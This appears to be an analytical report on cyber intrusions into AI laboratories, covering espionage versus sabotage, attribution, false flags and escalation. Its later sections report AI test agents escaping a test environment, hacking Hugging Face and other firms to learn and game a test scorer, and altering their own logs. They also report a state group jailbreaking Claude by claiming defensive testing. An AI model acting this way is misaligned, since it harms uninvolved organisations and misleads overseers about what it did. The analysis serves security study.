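The public evidence does not connect Volt Typhoon with AI in particular. Neither CISA nor Lumen's Black Lotus Labs lists AI laboratories or data centers among the affected sectors, and both explain the targets by their value in a crisis or conflict. Most victims remain unnamed, however, so they could include a utility that supplies a data center. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites unnamed sources who say that Energy Department facilities have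 been affected too. The department's laboratories carry out nuclear weapons research and run some of the country's largest supercomputers, so an intruder could have several reasons to be there.

### The same test applied to AI

The agencies' reasoning about targets gives different answers in different parts of an AI project.

| Where the victim finds the foothold | What a spy could learn there | What a saboteur could do there | What the location suggests |
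|---|---|---|---|
| **Controls of a substation or water plant** | Little beyond how the plant works | Cut off power or cooling | Preparation for sabotage |
| **A utility's metering records** | How much power the data center uses, and when | Little, unless the network leads to the controls | Probably spying |
| **A laboratory's test results or internal forum** | How good the newest model is and what the researchers are trying | Little, unless the network leads to the training systems | Probably spying |
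| **The systems that run the training** | How far the run has progressed, and how it works | Corrupt the model or stop the run | Almost nothing |

Unlike most of what utilities hold, metering records are worth spying on. Thousands of chips working in step on one training run can make a site's demand for power rise and fall in a recognizable pattern. Detailed readings might therefore show a rival when a run started and stopped, which it could not learn from the size of the building, but they would not show how good the model was.

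The reasoning that pointed to sabotage in a water utility doesn't help inside the training systems. If spies and saboteurs are equally likely to break in there, finding an intruder should not change an investigator's estimate of whether the goal is sabotage. A government would go on expecting sabotage or ordinary spying, whichever it expected before.

An intruder's behavior is also weaker evidence of its intent in a laboratory than in a utility. A state that wanted only a warning of dangerous progress might enter a laboratory's network, renew its stolen passwords every few months, look at a few results and otherwise stay inactive. Volt Typhoon behaved much like this in the utilities, where the agencies took it as a sign of planned disruption. In a laboratory, the same restraint would fit a cautious spy equally well.

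The third condition for the cybersecurity dilemma, that the victim cannot tell the two intruders apart in time, therefore holds for the training systems but largely fails for the controls of a power or water plant. This hardly reassures the victim, which can tell that someone has prepared an attack but may not know what would trigger it. A substation that supplies a data center may also supply a town, a port or a military base, so a foothold there could be meant for use in a war over Taiwan or to stop a training run that goes too far.

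## How would a government judge the purpose of an intrusion it has found?

A government would judge the purpose of an intrusion by combining what investigators found in the network with what it already believed about the intruder. The technical evidence is usually incomplete when leaders have to make their first decisions, so their earlier beliefs can determine what they conclude. During a crisis, they could interpret a foothold as preparation for an attack even if they would have considered it ordinary spying in a quiet year.

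### From the laboratory to the national leadership

A laboratory's security staff are normally the first to see evidence of an intrusion. This evidence is technical, such as a login from an odd place or a program that nobody remembers installing. The staff can work out which systems the intruder reached, but they usually know little about the foreign government that might be responsible or its other operations. An intelligence agency may know those things, but it needs the laboratory's records to connect them with the intrusion. National leaders will mostly work from a short summary.

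In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran the intruder's code on a data-processing machine. The intruder then collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face discovered the break-in with an alarm system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise.

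Investigators used AI agents to reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events and to separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. The investigators first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because a request to analyze attack code looks much like a request from an attacker. They then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers.

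When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it had closed the entry point, rebuilt the affected machines, brought in outside specialists and informed law enforcement. It had found no tampering with its public models. But it did not know whether the intruder had reached customers' data, who was responsible, or which AI model had driven the attack.

Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They had escaped from a test environment and searched for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own*. Hugging Face had already suspected a frontier laboratory because of the agent's sophistication, as Satter (2026) reported in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. But the public learned the motive from OpenAI, and a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to disclose its own.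 An analyst deciding between state espionage and sabotage would probably not have considered that an AI system was trying to cheat on a test.

The investigation was still unfinished two weeks after the first disclosure, even though both companies were cooperating. By then Hugging Face had released a 23-page report, but OpenAI had not finished its internal review, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) said that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, were helping to check its understanding of what the models had done.

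A state's intrusion would probably take longer to investigate, since the intruder might have been inside for years and deleted records. An intrusion can also go unnoticed until someone looks for it. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson report in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* that Anthropic's models broke into outside organizations during tests as early as April 2026. Anthropic found out only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to audit its own testing.

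A private company decides when to tell the government about an intrusion and how to describe its severity, unless a law requires it to report at once. In 2023 OpenAI's executives did not tell the police about the break-in at its internal forum. SweClockers' *Open AI hackat* reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at the company, thought its security left it vulnerable to larger intrusions by foreign states, but its leaders disagreed. A government that hears only from the executives may never learn of such a disagreement.

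Executives have reasons to delay reporting an intrusion. An early report may be wrong, and it may lead officials to ask for a halt to a training run while competitors continue theirs. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that some OpenAI staff left talks with management believing it cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. The article also says that extra security could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to sell shares. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and it reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. A company might also exaggerate an intrusion by blaming a foreign state, since that is less embarrassing than a break-in by an amateur.

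The largest laboratories now employ people who know the security agencies well. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) mentions an FBI veteran who heads OpenAI's corporate security, a former NSA director on its board, and a former CIA deputy director on Anthropic's national security advisory council. These people know whom to contact at the agencies, but they may be quicker than an ordinary engineer to suspect a foreign state.

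In the autumn of 2026, the US Director of National Intelligence linked a recording device found at OpenAI to a contest between nations before anyone had publicly established the device's purpose. Security staff found it in an executive meeting room two days after someone had planted it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office*. OpenAI went to the FBI, which arrested a Saudi employee on October 9. Within weeks of the discovery, the Director, Jay Clayton, said the case underscored why "winning the global super intelligence race" mattered to national security. An Israeli news report, ynet's *סערה ב-OpenAI*, noted that it was still unclear what the man had planned to do with the recordings.

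The first decision after a network intrusion is what to do about the intruder's foothold. The laboratory will want to expel the intruder at once, as Hugging Face did. An intelligence agency may prefer to watch for a while, because an intruder who starts to change files reveals more than one who has lost access. But watching puts the training run at risk. Leaders must also decide whether to pause the run and whether to accuse or retaliate against anyone. They may have to decide without knowing how long the intruder has been inside or whether there is a second foothold.

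### The three factors that sway the judgment

Buchanan names three things likely to sway leaders in this position: how much they trust the intruding state, how critical the network is, and how threatening they think network intrusions are in general.

American officials have little trust in China on AI. Arnold wrote in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (2025) that Chinese intelligence services were "very likely" targeting American laboratories. An official who believed this, and agreed with Hendrycks and Khoja that states have reason to sabotage a rival's project, would be slow to accept a harmless explanation for a newly found intrusion.

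Distrust can also mislead officials who do not yet know who the intruder is. In 1998, during what became known as Solar Sunrise, someone broke into American military networks, and senior officials feared that Saddam Hussein's hackers were about to launch a crippling attack. The intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who did it for fun, as Buchanan recounts in Nye and colleagues.

A government's view of how critical a frontier laboratory's network is depends on what it thinks the models can do. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026). That month the White House also barred Anthropic from releasing its models to non-US citizens, and it later told OpenAI to pause the release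 of more powerful models. The Spokesman-Review reports that the White House has since lifted these restrictions. A government that takes such steps already treats the laboratories as a matter of national security.

Even so, stopping a training run would not cut off a city's electricity. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) suggests that a wide gap in AI could lead a state to strike its rival's AI infrastructure. It leaves open how escalatory such a strike would be, because much depends on how heavily the rival's armed forces rely on AI. A victim would probably react more strongly to an intruder in a laboratory that supplied its military than in one that only made consumer chatbots, though the same company may make chatbots and supply the military.

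Officials' general view of intrusions affects how they interpret each one. In the late 1990s, after a large Russian espionage campaign against unclassified American networks, the deputy secretary of defense told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". New AI models give officials more reason for alarm. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, says most assessments suggest that China already has models with remarkable hacking abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year.

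*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that if AI shortens the time an attack takes, states have less need to place destructive tools in advance. More of the footholds that victims find would then be for spying. But those footholds would also be more dangerous, because the intruder could use them to launch an attack more quickly.

### How identical evidence can lead to opposite decisions

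Bayes' rule shows how these beliefs combine with new evidence. It starts with a prior, the probability that a government gives to an attack before it sees the evidence, and revises it according to how often attackers and spies would leave that evidence:

P(attack | evidence) = P(evidence | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(evidence | attack) × P(attack) + P(evidence | espionage) × P(espionage)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that a government has found a foothold in a laboratory's training systems. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the intruder is preparing an attack and a 90 percent chance that the purpose is espionage. Investigators then learn that the intruder has write access, so it can change files as well as read them. Suppose 90 percent of attack preparations include write access, as do 60 percent of espionage operations, because spies often take whatever permissions they can get.

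Suppose a government assumes that 10 percent of such footholds are for attack and the rest are for espionage, and that 90 percent of attack footholds and 60 percent of espionage footholds have write access. Of 1,000 footholds, 90 attack footholds and 540 espionage footholds would have write access, so the probability that a foothold with write access was for attack would be about 14 percent. In a crisis, the government might instead assume that 40 percent of footholds are for attack. Then 360 of each kind would have write access, and the probability would be 50 percent.

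Suppose also that reacting, for example by disabling the intruder's own networks, causes 10 units of harm and averts an attack that would cause 50. Reacting makes sense if the probability of an attack is above 10 divided by 50, or 20 percent. The government therefore holds back in calm and reacts in the crisis, although its investigators have found the same thing in both cases. Leaders would not have to be very frightened to react, since a prior of 15 percent would already raise the probability to 21 percent.

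Other findings would change the estimate by different amounts. Each row of the table starts again from the prior.

| What investigators find | How often in attack preparations | How often in espionage | Chance of attack, calm (prior 10%) | Chance of attack, crisis (prior 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Write access** | 90% | 60% | 14% | 50% |
| **Read-only access** | 10% | 40% | 3% | 14% |
| **A destructive payload** | 50% | 1% | 85% | 97% |
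| **No payload after a full search** | 50% | 99% | 5% | 25% |

A destructive payload is code written to do damage. Spies seldom need one, so finding one is strong evidence that the intruder intends an attack, and it would justify a reaction even in calm times. Not finding one is much weaker evidence of spying, because an attacker may not have installed it yet. Half of the attackers in the example have not, so in the crisis even a full search that found no payload would leave the estimate above the 20 percent threshold.

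The threshold also depends on how well the reaction works and whether the intruder retaliates. If the reaction prevented the attack only half the time, the threshold would rise to 40 percent. If retaliation raised the government's loss from reacting from 10 to 30 units, the threshold would rise to 60 percent, and the government would hold back even in the crisis. Lindsay, in Nye and colleagues, similarly argues that high stakes can make de-escalation attractive, for instance when the discovery convinces the victim that it would lose a war. Removing the foothold involves a much smaller loss. If that loss were only one unit, the government should remove the foothold whenever the chance of an attack was above 2 percent.

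### What an intruder could do to show a limited purpose

A state that wanted only to spy could limit itself to read-only access, so that its intrusion would look less threatening if the victim found it. In the example, this would be enough to keep the victim from reacting in a crisis, because its estimate of the chance of sabotage would be 14 percent instead of the 50 percent it would reach after finding write access. The spy would give up the option of sabotage, but a saboteur could also enter with read-only access and obtain more later. If saboteurs started with read-only access as often as spies did, the victim would learn nothing about the intruder's purpose from finding it, and its estimate would stay at 40 percent.

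The intruder could also use an implant that does only one job and cannot receive new instructions. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that investigators may sometimes infer intent more easily from a captured AI implant than from current hacking tools. Such evidence would reassure them only if the intruder could not easily update the implant or replace it with a more aggressive one, and the paper assumes that this will usually be trivial. A fixed implant would also probably stop working when engineers changed the system around it, so the intruder would lose access more often.

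A state could privately tell its rival where the foothold was and say that it was only for monitoring. But the state would be admitting to the intrusion, and the laboratory would close the foothold at once. The rival might also suspect that the state had given up one foothold to draw attention away from another.

Buchanan recommends that states make gestures that require giving up something useful, such as disclosing zero-day vulnerabilities. These would build trust before an intrusion was found. They would not show what a particular foothold was for, but they could lower the victim's prior. In the example, a victim that started at 10 percent instead of 40 would hold back after finding write access. However, outsiders cannot see how many vulnerabilities a state has kept, so the state could disclose only the ones it needed least.

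### How a deadline changes the numbers

Leaders might believe one side is only months from a model that would give it a decisive advantage. Arnold's essay in AI Frontiers cited forecasts that superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027. Delaney thinks a state with a large enough lead could use its AI to interfere with its adversaries' AI development.

If the laboratory that found the foothold was the one about to finish, its rival would have a stronger motive for sabotage, so the prior probability of sabotage should be higher. A government that would normally start at 10 percent might start at 30, and finding write access would then raise its estimate to 39 percent.

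If the intruder's country was about to finish first, even a short delay could make the victim lose the race. If that raised the loss from an attack from 50 to 200, the threshold for reacting would fall from 20 percent to 5. The calm government that held back at 14 percent would now react, even if a full search found no payload. Assuming the two findings are independent, that result would lower its estimate only to about 8 percent.

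A deadline also limits the evidence. If a full search takes three weeks and leaders have to decide in one, they may have to judge the intrusion by write access alone, which does little to distinguish spies from saboteurs.

But a deadline can also increase the loss from reacting. If the government reacts by halting the laboratory's own training run and checking it for damage, each lost week matters more as the finish approaches. Suppose the loss from reacting rises from 10 to 40 while the loss from an attack rises to 200. The threshold is then back at 20 percent, and the calm government would let the run continue. Retaliating against the rival would not directly slow the laboratory, so a government close to the deadline might prefer retaliation to a pause, even though a pause would give investigators time to learn what the intruder had done.

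## How could the wrong party be blamed?

A government could blame the wrong party because investigators identify intruders mainly from traces that someone else can copy, steal or leave by accident. In the last section's examples, the victim knew which country was inside its network and only had to work out why. In practice, a victim has to work out both who the intruder is and why they are there, often from the same incomplete records.

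Attribution means working out who carried out an intrusion and how confident to be in that answer. Investigators trace the intrusion to particular machines, then to the people who controlled them, and finally to whoever gave the orders. They can identify the right machines but still blame the wrong government, and a leader considering retaliation mostly cares about which government was responsible.

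### How investigators identify an intruder

| Evidence | Why it helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Tools** | Hacking groups often reuse their own code | Groups also share, steal and imitate code |
| **Infrastructure** | A group may run many operations from the same servers | The intruder may have hijacked those servers from someone else |
| **Targets** | The choice of victims may match one government's interests | Several governments may want the same secrets, and some victims are accidental |
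| **Mistakes** | A forgotten file can reveal more than the intruder intended | The intruder may have planted it |
| **Other intelligence** | An informant or an intercepted message may reveal who gave the order | The agency may be unable to show it to anyone without losing the source |

Cisco Talos, the network equipment maker's security research arm, points out that two unconnected groups can produce similar malware because both took code from the same source. Investigators therefore look for several kinds of evidence that agree, as Proofpoint did when it linked the phishing of AI policy experts to TA419. But agreement is less convincing if one theft could explain all of it, because an intruder who takes over a rival's servers may also get the rival's tools and list of victims.

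Agencies grade their confidence because parts of the same finding can rest on very different evidence. In *Turla group exploits Iranian APT to expand coverage of victims* (2019), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it "very likely" that two hacking tools came from Iran. It said the people behind the tools were "almost certainly" unaware that another group, Turla, was using them. It described Turla itself only as "suspected" to be based in Russia. A leader told only that Russia used Iranian tools would not know how confident the center was in each of these judgments.

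How sure a government must be of the intruder's identity depends on what it plans to do. In the last section's crisis example, the government thought an attack 50 percent likely. Disabling the intruder's networks would do 10 units of harm, but would avert 50 if an attack was coming. Suppose that disabling an innocent country's networks would do 40 units of harm, because that country might retaliate, and would avert none. The government should then act only if it is more than about 73 percent sure that it has the right country. It can expel the intruder from the laboratory without knowing which country is responsible.

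### The forged evidence in Olympic Destroyer

Hackers attacked the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on opening day, February 9, 2018, with file-wiping malware now known as Olympic Destroyer. Within days, researchers had found features in it that they associated with hackers from China, Russia and North Korea, according to *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Estonia. *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018), published by the security company Recorded Future on February 14, suggested that this mixture might itself be a sign of a false flag, an operation built to look like someone else's work.

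The strongest clue pointed to North Korea. The Russian security company Kaspersky described it on its research site, Securelist. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record in each program, called the Rich header, which lists the tools and versions used to build it. Two programs with identical headers therefore probably came from the same development environment. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component was identical to one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

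The researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows file that did not exist when those tools came out, and its startup code could only have come from Visual Studio 2010. The researchers concluded that the attackers had deliberately copied the header from the North Korean malware. Another version of the wiper, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang, had a genuine header, probably because the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to forge it.

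Kaspersky's staff had noticed the match with Lazarus on February 13 but held back from naming anyone because it seemed "too good to be true". They had also examined an affected site in South Korea, and according to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the motive and methods they found there did not fit Lazarus. They might well have accepted the forged header if they had examined only the malware.

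Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea but did not identify the forger. In October 2020, 32 months after the attack, the US Justice Department announced charges against six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over Olympic Destroyer and several other attacks. An indictment is an accusation that a court must test before it counts as proof.

The forgers had chosen a suspect that many people would have thought of anyway after an attack on an event in South Korea. This is the easiest kind of deception, because it fits what the victim already believes. China would be an obvious choice for anyone who wanted an American laboratory to blame the wrong country, since American officials already expect Chinese intelligence services to be breaking in.

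### Turla's use of Iranian tools and servers

In the Turla case, the evidence pointing to Iran was genuine. The NCSC first described two tools, Neuron and Nautilus, as Turla's in November 2017. Nearly two years later, after studying more victims with the NSA, it concluded that the tools were very likely Iranian and that Turla had taken them over. CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019), citing the security company Symantec, identified the Iranian group as APT34, also known as OilRig.

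Some of the best evidence was the order of events. On several victims' machines, the implant had been installed from an internet address associated with Iranian hackers, and servers associated with Turla had connected to it later, which required the Iranians' cryptographic keys. Turla had also searched for one Iranian backdoor at internet addresses in at least 35 countries, and investigators recovered a log of this search covering more than 3,500 addresses. The search suggested that Turla knew a lot about the Iranian tools but didn't know everywhere they were installed, so the two groups were probably not working together.

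Turla had also broken into the computers from which the Iranians ran their operations. It copied files, recordings of the operators' keystrokes, lists of active victims with their passwords, and the code it needed to build the tools. In some cases it used an Iranian control panel to make victims' machines download Turla's malware. RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, reported that the victims would have thought Iran was attacking them. The campaign lasted 18 months, according to SC Media's *Russian Turla group masqueraded as Iranian hackers*.

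News reports described Turla as posing as Iranian, but the NCSC said only that the group used the tools and access to gather intelligence for itself. Turla may have wanted them mainly because they were useful, with the misleading evidence as an added benefit. Conversely, between 2017 and 2019, an investigator who found Neuron on a network and knew it only as a Turla tool might have blamed Russia for an Iranian intrusion.

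The same technique would be especially dangerous in an AI laboratory. Suppose China had a foothold in an American training system and used it only to read progress logs. If a third country took over the foothold and corrupted the training run, American investigators would find Chinese code, Chinese servers and a sabotaged model. China could truthfully deny the sabotage but not the intrusion, and few people in Washington would believe the denial. A state that keeps a foothold for spying therefore risks being blamed for whatever another intruder does with it. That risk grows with the number of footholds, and MAIM gives states reasons to hold several.

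### Intruders that no government directed

An AI system can also break into a company without anyone ordering it to, as OpenAI's test agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026. The main attack ran from July 11 to 13. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it could not tell whether the agents ran on a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or on an open model anyone could download.

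Many of the leads pointed to computers and accounts that belonged to other people. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the agents had operated from a cloud computer rented by an uninvolved customer, logged in with credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and stored material in a stranger's account at another company. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack partly because it recovered some of the agents' logs from the cloud computer.

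OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had exposed its data. Two days later, an alarm in OpenAI's research systems led it to examine what some of its test agents had been doing. On July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files in the stranger's account. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and that its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The companies realized they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI announced it the next day.

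For a week after the attack ended, OpenAI could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong. A government that asked a rival about such an intrusion during that week might have received an honest but false denial, even through a channel like the one the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up for AI incidents. The government would probably have taken the later correction as an admission that the rival had lied.

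The companies' first public accounts also differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's later report shows that these were parts of one attack, in which agents used exposed credentials to publish datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Both companies wanted to find out what had happened, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. Two hostile governments would have been much quicker to see the discrepancy as a cover-up.

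#### What METR found

Investigators took longer to work out the motive. Hugging Face's published timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), explained the whole intrusion as an attempt to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. Three weeks later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a somewhat different explanation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR worked with a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, and had access to the agents' reasoning. It thought the agents had mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on tasks impossible to solve honestly.

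METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they improvised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents assigned work to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. An outside investigator would normally take this much coordinated effort as a sign of a state, since only the largest kind of operation RAND described would have had room for 700 people. Inferring a state from the scale of an attack was reasonable when skilled people were scarce, but the inference becomes much weaker once one company's test can start tens of thousands of agents.

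The agents had also tampered with records of their own behavior. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had at least once made it look as if it had run a different command. The changes were small and meant to fool the test's scorer, not investigators. Even so, a laboratory trying to prove its innocence, or to confess accurately, cannot assume that its agents' logs are correct.

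OpenAI chose the dates that METR's inquiry covered and could redact non-public information, though METR said its report disclosed any redactions that mattered to its conclusions. The transcripts were so numerous and long that METR left much of the analysis to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". But METR's main findings rest on the messages and reasoning that the agents under investigation produced at the time, which are better evidence of motive than investigators get from most human hackers.

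#### If the model had been Chinese

The security writer Schneier asked readers to imagine the same attack by a Chinese company's model. He thought it "would be an international crisis". American investigators might correctly trace the attack to the company but wrongly conclude that Beijing had ordered it. They would have some reason to think so, because leading Chinese AI companies work closely with the state.

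A victim could also mistake deliberate spying for an accident. Now that several companies have admitted to accidents of this kind, a government caught spying could claim that a model had escaped from a test. To check the claim, the victim would need the agents' instructions and transcripts, which the accused state would hold. OpenAI let outsiders examine more than a thousand transcripts, but a military or intelligence agency would be very unlikely to do the same.

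#### Other companies' models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to audit 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Claude models had broken into three organizations while trying to complete hacking exercises, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

In one of these incidents, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company whose scanner had automatically installed the package to check it for malware. Claude had not known that the company existed when it uploaded the package, but it stole the company's credentials and used them to go further into its systems. Investigators at the company would naturally have asked who wanted to attack a security firm, and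 any answer would have been wrong, because a target's identity helps identify the attacker only if the attacker chose that target.

Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May 2026, but the public learned of this only in September, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal story. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said that Gemini had stopped before doing further damage and that the company had not needed to announce the incident because its safety checks had worked. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google had notified the authorities. Meta has disclosed a similar incident, and Anthropic has reported a fourth incident of its own. All the known cases come from American companies, some of which checked for incidents only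 after a competitor had disclosed one, so there are probably others that nobody has found or admitted.

### When hackers use someone else's AI

Human hackers now use AI models too, and a model's nationality is weak evidence of the hackers' nationality. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to do most of the work in attacks on about thirty organizations. Anthropic had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got Claude to take part by telling it that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security company. A victim who studied only the attack itself would have found an American model using mostly widely available hacking tools.

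Anthropic could see more than the victims could because the hackers were using its service. A company that hosts a model has records of who opened the accounts, what they asked for and when they were active. Investigators did not have these records when hackers typed their own commands, and they won't have them if hackers run the model themselves.

*Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds* (Ticong, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China have begun running AI inside the cloud systems of organizations they have broken into. They use the victims' computing power and are less exposed to outside monitoring. An attack launched from such a system would seem to come from the victim, and no AI company would have a record of it.

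AI may also make forgery easier. The people who forged the Olympic Destroyer header had to know that investigators used such headers as evidence, and they made mistakes. A model given the published research on a hacking group could help an intruder imitate the group's code and habits more consistently. Defenders can use similar models to look for inconsistencies, as Hugging Face did to separate real damage from decoys, so it is not yet clear which side gains more.

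### How far attribution has improved

Capable states are probably now hard to fool for long. Kaspersky exposed the forged header within about a month, without access to any government's secret intelligence. Turla had real Iranian tools and servers, but British and American agencies still worked out what it had done. A single piece of evidence that doesn't fit can expose a forgery, and the forger may not know about every piece that investigators can check.

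But successful deceptions do not appear in the record. Dark Reading's *Russian Hackers Using Iranian APT's Infrastructure in Widespread Attacks* reported that the Turla case was believed to be the first publicly known one in which a state-backed group hijacked a rival state's infrastructure to reach more victims. Other states may have done it unnoticed. The NSA had already shown that it could get the necessary access when it followed Chinese hackers to their own computers. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, declined to comment on Western operations when it exposed Turla, according to Reuters' *Hacking the hackers* (2019).

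Public attribution has also been slow in most of the cases described so far. The delays in the table include the time before anyone noticed the intrusion.

| Case | When it happened | When the public learned who was responsible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Olympic Destroyer** | February 2018 | October 2020, from US charges | 32 months |
| **Turla's use of Iranian tools** | By November 2017 | June 2019 for one victim, October 2019 for the wider campaign | At least 19 months |
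| **Volt Typhoon** | Mid-2021 or earlier | May 2023 | Nearly two years or more |
| **Gemini's intrusions** | May 2026 | September 2026 | About four months |
| **Hugging Face** | July 11–13, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | Eight days |

Governments often know more than they announce, and know it earlier, so these gaps overstate how long leaders wait for a private assessment. The gaps matter more when a government needs to convince others. An ally that has not seen the secret evidence may hesitate to support retaliation, and the accused state can publish a rival explanation, as China did over Volt Typhoon. Attribution was quick in the Hugging Face case mainly because OpenAI recognized its own agents and came forward. Without its help, investigators would have had the name of an OpenAI server, which could equally have meant that OpenAI was another victim.

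A state can attribute attacks faster and with more certainty by watching its rivals' hackers from inside the hackers' own networks, as the NSA did. This access could show who sabotaged a laboratory and who was wrongly blamed for it. But a rival that discovers the intrusion will have to decide whether it is meant for attribution or for attack.

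## Do discovered intrusions lead to escalation?

Governments that discovered intrusions have seldom escalated. Escalation here means that at least one side thinks the conflict has crossed an important threshold, such as from hacking to military force. Most governments instead repaired their networks and then complained, imposed sanctions or hacked back on a similar scale. This record is strong evidence about peacetime spying, but almost all of it comes from periods when neither side expected a war or feared that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage.

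### How governments have responded

Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness surveyed cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that targets tended to respond only to the less severe ones. The responses were usually tit-for-tat, within one step of the original incident in severity, and seemed meant to check the intruder rather than to gain the upper hand (quoted in Borghard and Lonergan, *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, 2019).

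Borghard and Lonergan knew of only two cases in which a state had answered hacking with military force. The United States used drones against the Islamic State's hackers in 2015, and Israel bombed Hamas cyber operatives in 2019. In both cases the state was already fighting the group and had little to fear from its retaliation. Neither strike widened the conflict.

Discovered intrusions can carry a small risk of escalation even if no past incident has escalated. Suppose researchers studied a hypothetical set of 200 comparable incidents and found no escalation. If the true chance of escalation were 1.5 percent per incident, they would still get this result about one time in twenty. At that rate, two rivals who discovered ten of each other's footholds a year would face a 14 percent chance of escalation every year. The real rate may be far lower, but the absence of past escalation is not enough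 to prove that. States also choose operations that they expect their rivals to tolerate, so responses may have been mild partly because the provocations were.

A government may tolerate even a very large espionage operation. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people, including forms on which applicants for security clearances list their relatives, debts and foreign contacts. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but the Obama administration never formally blamed China and announced no retaliation. Michael Hayden, who had led both the NSA and the CIA, said he would have taken the equivalent Chinese records without hesitation.

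The other case came to light in December 2020. Russia's foreign intelligence service had hidden malicious code in an update to network management software made by SolarWinds, a Texas company. About 18,000 customers received the update, and the intruders then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. One senator called the operation virtually a declaration of war. In April 2021 the Biden administration formally blamed Russia, imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats, partly in response to other Russian actions such as election interference. Although the White House said the operation had given Russia the ability to spy on or potentially disrupt more than 16,000 computer systems, its public response was the kind that governments use against spies.

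There was little public pressure to do more. In a poll described in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack*, only 48 percent of Americans had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about the intrusion.

These cases suggest that size alone does not make an intrusion lead to escalation. They are less informative about a foothold in a training run. The OPM records had already been stolen, so retaliation could only have punished the thief. A government that finds an intruder in an unfinished training run may believe it can still prevent the damage by acting quickly, and that belief makes striking first attractive.

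### What surveys and war games have found

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people react differently to cyberattacks and physical attacks that do the same harm, and described the experiment in Good Authority, a political science publication. Almost 1,100 Americans, recruited through an online labor market, each read about a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear attack on critical infrastructure. The severity of the consequences also varied.

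When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes for a cyberattack, 55 percent for a conventional attack, and 62 percent for a nuclear one. The reason for the gap is unclear, as *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of public support for retaliation, notes. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may be unable to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands, or may find it less frightening without bombs or bullets.

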